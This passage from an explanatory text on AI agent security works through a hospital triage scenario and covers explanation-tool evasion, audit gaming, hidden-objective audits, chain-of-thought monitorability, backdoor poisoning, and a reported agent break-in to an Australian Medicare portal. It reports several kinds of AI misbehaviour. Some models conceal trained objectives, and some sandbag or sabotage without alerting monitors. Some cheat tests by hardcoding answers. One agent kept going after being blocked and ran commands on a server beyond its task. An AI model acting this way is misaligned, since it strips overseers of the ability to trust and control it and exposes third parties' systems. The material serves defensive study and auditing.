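
The experts in Jenkins and colleagues' study disagreed about whether contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, still works for agents. Some wanted to discard it. When one agent negotiates with another on a patient's behalf, there may be no settled norms to apply, and a single instruction can take an agent through several settings at once. Others thought the basic idea was sound and wanted new ways to apply it.

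The agent experiments give the second group some support. A human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of Guo and colleagues' decisions about which details an agent should withhold, so the theory can produce usable rules for familiar situations. The disagreements were mostly about how much detail a task needed, such as whether hotel staff should know a guest's preferences. But Guo and colleagues had already removed the hardest cases by asking a language model to judge each detail from the viewpoints of three people, who worry about privacy a lot, somewhat and hardly at all, and keeping only the details that all three would withhold. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence about situations in which people's expectations differ. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that their own judgements may not hold in other cultures or organisations.

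Agents may also change the norms by which people judge them. If every hospital's agent pasted full messages into booking forms, booking companies would come to expect it, and after a few years the practice might look normal. Nissenbaum's theory still gives grounds to object, because under it a customary flow must also serve the purposes of its setting. Patients who knew that a booking company would read their messages might stop telling their doctors about their drinking or their marriages, and their care would suffer. For the hospital, revising the theory seems more sensible than replacing it, because medicine has long-standing norms of confidentiality and the hospital mainly needs to turn them into rules about what its agent may send to whom. The case for a new theory is stronger where agents deal mostly with one another and no profession has worked out what they owe the people they represent.

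## Does interpretability make a system more secure?

Nobody at the hospital could explain why the message about jaw pain, a possible sign of a heart attack, ranked so low. Engineers can look for the reason in several ways, all of which can help a defender. The strength of the evidence depends on the method and on whether the supplier, or the model itself, can influence the explanation.

### Outputs, internal activity and written reasoning

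An engineer can fit an explanation to the agent's outputs without looking inside the agent. She changes the message in many small ways, records how its rank moves, and builds a simple model that reproduces the pattern. She might find that the word "jaw" pushes messages down the queue. She could also find that the ranking depends on spelling, or on a phrase that an attacker planted through data poisoning.

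If she has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, she can also analyse its internal activity. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates this activity into "features", patterns that people can often label. For example, the message might activate a feature that usually responds to dentistry. This analysis could also expose a hidden objective that the supplier's tests never triggered.

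Many language models also write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The agent might write "jaw pain, probably dental, can wait", which a nurse can read without special training. Monitoring software can search this text for signs that the agent is following instructions from a patient's attachment. But the model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its replies, so the text may leave out what caused the ranking.

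A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Galinkin cites research in which explanations made people more confident in a model's predictions even when the explanations were wrong. A nurse who would have phoned the patient might instead accept "probably dental" and not call.

### A model that passes the explanation test

LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining outputs, automate the engineer's experiment. To explain a model *f*'s decision about an input *x*, they generate variations *x′* and look for a simple model *g* that minimises

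Σ π(*x′*) × [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The first part measures how far *g*'s outputs are from *f*'s, and the weight π is larger for variations close to *x*. Ω penalises complicated explanations. The features with the largest weights in *g* become the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the variations often look nothing like real data. Random changes might produce a 19-year-old defendant with 30 years of convictions, for example. They trained a detector to recognise such artificial records and built a model *e* around it:

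*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

On the COMPAS data, the biased model *f* predicted that every black defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. The other model, ψ, used only a harmless feature. Real defendants therefore got *f*'s predictions, while the explanation tool mostly received ψ's.

| Data | LIME explanations that pointed away from race or gender | SHAP explanations that did so | Decisions that still matched the biased model in the SHAP attack |
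|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates by community | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME attack, every decision still matched the biased model. SHAP was harder to fool. When ψ used two harmless features, the attack removed race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% to 71% of SHAP explanations.

The attack fails if the detector can't distinguish probes from real records. A model built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a hospital could use a tool its supplier hadn't prepared for. It could also probe the agent with realistic messages that differ in one detail, as the triage benchmarks do. The simplest defence is to audit real decisions by group, which would have exposed *e* immediately because it stayed biased against real people.

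### Plausible explanations of an unfair model

A dishonest supplier may not need to change the model at all. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, took an unfair model and searched for a fairer-looking account of its decisions. Their program, LaundryML, generates short lists of if-then rules and looks for those that minimise

(1 − β) × misclassification + β × unfairness + λ*K*

Misclassification is the share of the model's decisions that the rules get wrong. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions under the rules, and *K* is the number of rules. A higher β makes the rules look fairer but match the model less closely.

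In census income data, the model's decisions had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. One rule list agreed with 90.8% of those decisions but had a gap of only 0.058. In reoffending data, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, though agreement was a less convincing 74.8%. Individual complaints were easier to answer. The program examined 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest comparison cases showed bias, and for each one found rules that gave the same answer with no measured unfairness.

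An explanation can be both accurate and misleading. Suppose the hospital agent flags 150 of 500 messages from fluent writers and 85 of 500 from patients who write halting English, a gap of 13 percentage points. Suppose also that the agent is explained by a set of rules that flags 35 more of the second group's messages and otherwise agrees with the agent. The rules match the agent on 96.5% of messages, but they show a gap of only 6 points because all 35 disagreements concern the group that the agent disadvantages. An auditor should therefore check which cases an explanation gets wrong as well as how many.

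*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that these explanations could also justify later decisions about other people, and that the method transferred to other models. The paper concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

Sometimes the supplier can choose which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her income were twice as high, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she belonged to the favoured group.

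Explanations can also conflict without any deliberate manipulation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) compared several models that imitated Amazon's product recommendations with similar accuracy. Their SHAP explanations contradicted each other because the models reached the same predictions in different ways. A hospital may therefore learn little about its supplier's model from explanations of a model that imitates it.

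### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

Internal analysis might avoid these problems because it examines the computation itself. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find an objective that the researchers had hidden in a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. The Anthropic researchers taught the language model about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

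*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

The methods in the original study included sparse autoencoders and unusual prompts. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model flaws, compared with 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Comparing the two teams doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the successful team also had the training data.

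Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents repeat the exercise with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Internal tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

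Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then rebuilt the model from an openly available one. After being trained to conceal its objective, it revealed almost nothing when given the same unusual prompts. However, one internal feature activated when the model exploited a flaw, for instance by adding a film recommendation or unnecessary decimal places. The feature also activated on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an audit team to the objective.

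### What the 2026 experiments add

*AuditBench* is a much larger test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, while others gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. An AI investigator running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

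| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the first words already chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked from outside the model, using a second AI to write varied prompts. They still needed to control the exact text the model received, which a supplier may not let its customers do.

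Internal tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by nearly 4 points when that training was stronger. In the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The investigator often failed to use good evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. The attempt to make models honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might make better use of internal tools, so the results don't show the limit of what these tools can do.

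In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly when a defender needs to look inside a model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, an example rule depended on low oversight, disabled logging and high risk. Some models gave the true reason for each decision, some gave no reason, and some confidently cited a false rule that used none of the information in the true one. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest.

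When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the reasons were missing or false, the best internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measured how strongly each piece of input influenced the decision. Several others, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add:

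gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2)

*I* is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's answers and reasons. If a true explanation has already revealed the rule, *I* is close to zero. A 5-point gain requires an *I* of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of information).

Auditors do better against models that haven't been trained to hide their behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified three such models, all trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. All these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether such results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

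### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to monitor while an agent is working. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out assigned sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

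These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, not that it does so on its own. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raised those flags relied on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

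OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a "looped" design, which can repeat internal computation without writing out each step. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who feared that other companies would take the technique further. He urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

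If the agent mentions an instruction from a patient's attachment in its reasoning, the hospital has good reason to stop it and investigate. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

### Who controls the explanation?

With the other methods, too, a defender can investigate a suspicious explanation whoever produced it, but a reassuring explanation is weak evidence if it came from the party being examined.

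| Method | Who could shape the result | When it helps a defender most |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fitted to outputs | The supplier, by detecting the probes or choosing the explanation | The hospital chooses the tool and tests real messages |
| Analysis of internal activity | Whoever trains the model or supplies the internal data | The hospital's auditors run the actual model and can check their findings against its behaviour |
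| Written reasoning | The model, and whoever trains or instructs it | The text reveals a problem that staff can confirm from the agent's actions |

Goyal and colleagues tested one way a supplier might cheat. An auditor asks how a model responded to one input, and the supplier hands over its response to another. In the hospital, a supplier could pass off the record of a fluently written message as the record of one in halting English. In experiments on 1,500 small classifiers, access to internal activity was decisive for detecting the swap. The layers closest to the input helped most, probably because they retain more detail about it. However, more queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for measuring unfairness. A hospital that can't get the weights can still learn a lot about fairness by testing the agent on enough messages.

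It should prioritize this testing over any explanation from its supplier. If the contract allows, an independent auditor could also run the exact version in use and examine its internal activity. This would require safeguards because detailed explanations can leak training data. The auditor could then test whether an apparent "dentistry" feature lowers the rank of heart-attack messages, for example by suppressing the feature and ranking the messages again.

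Even a faithful explanation won't protect patients unless someone can act on it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations must suit the people who use them and be tied to specific duties and powers to intervene. If the agent mistakes a possible heart attack for toothache, the nurse needs to know while there is still time to call the patient.

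## How can an autonomous system be held to account?

Suppose a patient who has found a lump in her breast has an examination booked for Thursday. She messages the hospital to say that Thursday is difficult and asks if someone could ring her. The hospital's agent cancels the examination and books a telephone call for the following week, and her diagnosis comes two months late. To hold anyone to account, the hospital has to establish identity (which agent acted), authority (for whom it acted and within what limits), evidence (what happened) and answerability (who must explain the outcome, repair it or pay for it). Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. For example, the hospital might know exactly what the agent did but have nobody responsible for telling the patient.

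### One booking, four parties

Several organisations could have contributed to the lost examination.

| Party | Contribution | Evidence it holds | What it could answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model read "Thursday is difficult" as a request to cancel | Model versions and test results | Correcting the model and warning other customers |
| Tool provider | Its booking software released the old slot before anyone approved the change | A record of each request to the calendar | Repairing the software |
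| Hospital | It let the agent cancel examinations and trained it to shorten waits | The agent's settings, the training objective and the medical record | Finding the patient, treating her and compensating her |
| Receptionist | She approved the change | The approval, with her name and the time | Explaining what she saw on the screen |

None of the parties made the whole mistake, and each could blame another. Jenkins and colleagues think the law already contains many of the necessary duties, but assigns them to roles and sectors that don't match how an agent's work passes between companies. They want researchers to develop models of responsibility that specify what each party controls, what evidence would show its part in an incident, and when a duty to monitor or compensate moves from one party to another.

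A hospital can also take on a supplier's duties without intending to. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Under that draft, anyone who put a high-risk system into service under their own name, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it would have had its provider's obligations. A hospital that put its own name on the agent could therefore have become responsible for much more than using it properly.

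The patient has dealt only with the hospital, so it makes sense for the hospital to answer to her first and recover its costs from the suppliers later. It can do this only if its contracts give it access to their records.

### Signed delegation

The shared login described earlier leaves it unclear which agent cancelled the examination and whether anyone had allowed it to. Giving each agent its own identity, as NIST has proposed, would show which agent acted, but not whether it had permission.

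A digital signature can show a third party who signed a document. The signer computes a value from the document with a private key, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature. The message authentication code that Alice and Bob used would not prove to a third party that Alice wrote the message, because they shared one key and Bob could have produced the code himself.

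South, Marro and colleagues (2025) applied this to agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their proposal extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, protocols for logging in and for granting one program limited access to another. It uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the two and specifies what the agent may do.

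In the hospital, the head of the booking office could sign a delegation *D* that reads "Agent 7 may book and move appointments at the breast clinic until 6 p.m. today, but may not cancel examinations." The signature is

*s* = Sign(*D*, private key)

When Agent 7 contacts the calendar, it presents *D* and *s* and proves that it holds its own key. The calendar checks the signature against the public key and confirms that the delegation has not expired or been withdrawn. It then compares the request with the limits, so it would refuse to cancel the examination. If Agent 7 passed the work to another agent, it would sign a further delegation, and the calendar would check that the new limits were no wider than the old ones.

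All this depends on someone writing sensible limits. South and colleagues suggest translating permissions from ordinary language into precise access rules, but the translation can be wrong, and a hurried manager may sign a permission as broad as "manage the clinic's appointments". A valid delegation also doesn't show that an action was good. If a patient's attachment contains hidden instructions to move him to the front of the queue and the agent follows them, its signature will still be genuine and the action will be within its limits.

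### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The hospital also needs a record that nobody can quietly rewrite after a complaint. It can build one with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

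Here *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, and *h*ₙ is its fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Agent 7 read message 118 | 4b1e |
| 2 | 09:02 Agent 7 cancelled Thursday's examination | c07a |
| 3 | 09:03 Agent 7 booked a telephone call | 91d3 |
| 4 | 09:10 Receptionist approved the change | e65f |

Suppose someone at the tool provider changes entry 2 to "Patient cancelled Thursday's examination". The new text gives a different fingerprint, say 2f88, which doesn't match the stored c07a. If the culprit replaces c07a with 2f88, entry 3 no longer matches its own fingerprint, which was computed from c07a. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every later fingerprint as well.

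Someone who controls the whole file can do that, and the forged chain will look perfect. The hospital therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outside body, such as a regulator. If the regulator received e65f at ten o'clock, no later forgery of these four entries can end in e65f. Entries made since the last fingerprint was sent can still be rewritten, so sending one every hour leaves up to an hour of entries exposed.

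The chain protects only what somebody wrote down. If the agent falsely recorded "patient asked to cancel" at 09:02, the log would preserve that entry. If the software never recorded the cancellation, the remaining entries would still form an unbroken chain. The calendar could keep a separate log for comparison. If it shows 42 changes in a day and the agent's log shows 41, staff know that something is missing. This won't help if one company runs both systems and wants to hide the change.

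Jenkins and colleagues hope that agents will eventually report their own part in a failure and alert people before risky decisions. Such reports could save investigators time, but the system under investigation produces them, which is also the weakness of a model's written reasoning. Fuller logs also expose more of the patient's life, so accountability conflicts with privacy, though the law requires some systems to keep records anyway.

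### Gaming an audit

An audit checks a system or its records against a standard. A supplier that expects to fail can try to change what the auditor sees. It can recognise test messages and rank them with a fairer model, as in the attack on explanation tools, or hand over a favourable selection of records. It can also pass the audit honestly and then install a different model.

Recognising the tests is very effective. Suppose the agent really flags messages from fluent writers 13 percentage points more often than messages in halting English. If the supplier recognises 90% of the auditor's messages and treats both groups equally in those cases, the auditor will measure a gap of

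0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.3 points.

Asking more questions of the same kind will only give a more precise measurement of the wrong number.

Godinot, Trédan and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* They assumed that the auditor can only query the model, and that the company may change it afterwards as long as its outputs for those queries stay the same. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries estimates a property such as demographic parity better than random choice does, because the company can keep every audited output and change the outputs for all other inputs. With simpler models, the audited outputs restrict what the company can change elsewhere, so choosing queries carefully can help.

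Audits can still be useful despite this result, because the hospital can remove one of the result's assumptions. If the auditor records the fingerprint of the model file, the hospital can check every day that the supplier has not replaced the file. This check requires access to the file, not just to the model's answers. In the 2021 draft that Urquhart and colleagues describe, some outside assessors could get full access to the training and test data, visit the developers' workplace and, on a reasoned request, see the source code.

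Auditors also need to be able to check the log against evidence from outside the system. An auditor could pick 60 bookings at random and ask the patients what happened, which could expose a false entry like the one the hash chain preserved. If 5% of the log entries about bookings are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the supplier can't predict which bookings the auditor will choose and that patients remember what they asked for.

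### What a human overseer needs

The log shows the receptionist's approval, so an investigator may conclude that a person was in control. But Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight needs more than a person nominally "in the loop". Overseers need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems, contesting decisions and putting things right.

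The receptionist may have had none of these, though her name on the approval makes her the easiest person to blame. The booking software had already released the slot at 09:02, eight minutes before she clicked, so she couldn't have prevented the cancellation. Her screen showed "examination changed to telephone call" but not the patient's message about a lump. Her manager had told her not to question clinical decisions, and no one had told her whom to call if she was worried. With 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, she had 72 seconds for each if she took no breaks.

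To fix this, the hospital would have to keep the old slot until a nurse approved the change, show the nurse the original message, allow her to overrule the agent, and name a doctor who must answer her questions the same day. It could then test the arrangement by adding a few deliberately wrong bookings to the queue and counting how many the nurses stop. If they stopped only a few, they were probably approving changes without checking them.

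Official advice covers parts of this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends that organisations consider live monitoring of agents, logs of their actions and outcomes, and ways to interrupt or halt them. The agency's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* also recommends appointing a named executive to be accountable for AI risks. That executive can make sure the nurses have enough time and information, but won't read the messages.

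### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI was evaluating a model internally and had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an old standalone portal that researchers use for aggregate figures.

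Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It entered the portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC). OpenAI later explained that the model had discovered how to run commands on the server by submitting them through the portal's public page, without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

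OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. However, Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists credentials among what the model consulted. EFE may have confused this with another incident that TechRadar describes, in which OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system.

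OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian, notes that critics faulted the company for not reporting the breach at the meeting.

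OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the email during a daily check the following afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident's impact "low", and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public five days later. He said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

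Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, after the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was better to give notice with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

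The limits on the model's authority failed on the day of the breach. OpenAI had given the model a research task that did not permit it to run commands on a government server, and the model continued after the portal blocked its requests. The portal's own controls also failed, because the server accepted commands from an anonymous visitor. A signed delegation would not have stopped the model there, because a delegation limits an agent only if the system it contacts checks for one.

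Identity and evidence failed mainly on the government's side. OpenAI's records were good enough to trace the activity to its model and reconstruct what the model had done, but nobody acted on them for 55 days. Services Australia didn't know it had an intruder and had no reason to look for one until it received the email. It then searched its logs to check that the agent had done nothing more than OpenAI reported. Nobody with the power to stop the agent was watching in June. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

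Answerability failed for longest, as OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the breach to send a message, which then took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. No rule clearly required the company to write at all. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. OpenAI has since explained itself and apologised, but it has paid no penalty. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

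On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced a new AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a time limit and exploring a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the 55 days before it discovered the breach.

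## When is misalignment a security problem?

Suppose the hospital agent cancels an examination for a man with a mole that has changed shape and books him an earlier telephone call instead, even though a doctor can't examine a mole by telephone. Three faults could have caused this. Another patient who wanted the slot may have sent an attachment with hidden instructions to free it. A clerk who wanted to keep slots for friends may have altered the training records so that the agent learned to move patients like this one to telephone calls. Or the agent may have been shortening waits as the hospital had trained it to do, without any attack.

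The calendar entry is the same in all three cases. Investigators can tell the cases apart by rerunning the booking in a copy of the system and changing one thing at a time.

| | Injected instruction | Poisoned training data | Badly specified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspicious text | The agent keeps the examination | The agent keeps it only if the text contained a trigger | The agent still cancels |
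| Give the full text to the model from before the suspect retraining | The agent probably still cancels | The agent keeps the examination | The agent still cancels |
| Retrain on vetted records with the same goal | The agent probably still cancels | The agent keeps the examination | The agent still cancels |
| Repair | Isolate the document, delete any notes the agent made from it, and limit what attachments can set in motion | Remove the records, go back to a clean version, and restrict who can write to the data | Change the goal and retrain |

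The test in the top row can mislead investigators if they use it alone. If the clerk planted a backdoor, deleting the trigger phrase will stop the cancellation and make the attack look like an injection. Running the same text through an older model should distinguish a backdoor from an injection. Investigators also need to repeat each test many times, because the agent may not make the same choice every time.

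Fixing the wrong cause can leave the next patient no safer. A filter for hidden instructions won't help if the problem is the goal, and a better goal won't remove the clerk's access to the records. The causes can also combine, since the hospital is less likely to notice false records that shorten the average wait.

Xu and colleagues also sort threats by source, but add a group of threats that develop as an agent interacts with tools, people and other agents. Such threats proved important in July 2026.

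### What goal integrity protects

Injection and poisoning can both divert an agent from its authorised objective, which violates goal integrity, a property in Baek and colleagues' taxonomy. A badly specified goal does not violate it, because the agent is still pursuing the objective the hospital authorised.

Suppose 100 patients write in one week, and 20 of them need an examination. A telephone call is available in 2 days and an examination in 10. If the agent books everyone correctly, the average wait is

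(80 × 2 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 3.6 days.

If the agent books telephone calls for everyone, the average falls to 2 days. An agent with perfect goal integrity would therefore book 20 useless calls.

The hospital could instead count a wait as over only when the patient gets the kind of appointment he needs. If the 20 patients had a call after 2 days and then waited 10 more for an examination, the average would be 4 days, so the agent would score better by booking the examinations at once. But someone other than the agent has to decide who needs an examination, or the agent could improve its score by deciding that fewer people do.

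Protecting a bad goal can also make it harder to correct. An agent that resists redirection should ignore orders from people who have no authority over its goal. In a hospital, such an agent may be unable to distinguish an attacker from a nurse who writes "stop moving patients with moles to telephone calls". The hospital therefore needs a way for nurses to object, and someone with the authority to change the goal when an objection is right.

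Baek and colleagues treat specification gaming as relevant to security when someone can manipulate or exploit the rewards, feedback or tests used to measure an agent's success. On that view, the telephone calls are a design error and become a security problem only if someone finds a way to profit from them.

### Whose values count?

The man with the mole might prefer a telephone call because he would lose a day's pay by coming in. His doctor wants to see the mole, the hospital wants to meet its target for waiting times, and another patient wants the slot. No goal can satisfy all of them, so the engineers can't work out what to build from the phrase "aligned with human values".

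Security controls can restrict who changes the agent's goal, but they can't ensure that the new goal is a good one. The hospital needs different rules for different disagreements. The man can refuse an examination once a clinician has explained the risk, but a manager should not refuse it on his behalf to meet a target. To allocate scarce slots, the hospital needs a published policy that patients can challenge.

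Training can also favour some people's values without anyone intending it. The hospital retrains its agent partly on clinicians' corrections, so the agent learns much more about what clinicians want than about what patients want. Su and colleagues propose an agent that assesses risks for itself and combines human feedback with rewards it generates internally. The hospital would still have to choose who gives the feedback.

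### How much poison an attacker needs

An attacker could tamper with the agent before the hospital buys it. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they use smaller, selected datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, but earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text to tamper with a model. Even 0.1% of a large model's pretraining text would be impractical to control.

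In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents to compromise larger models. They pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

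The attack's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data during fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

However, gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and users would notice it quickly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive post-training. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

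Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and put their models through clean post-training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent could issue a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

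| Model size | Trigger that occurs in ordinary use | Rare trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on capability tests. A hospital that ran the usual tests on such an agent would probably find nothing wrong. The attack still worked occasionally on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

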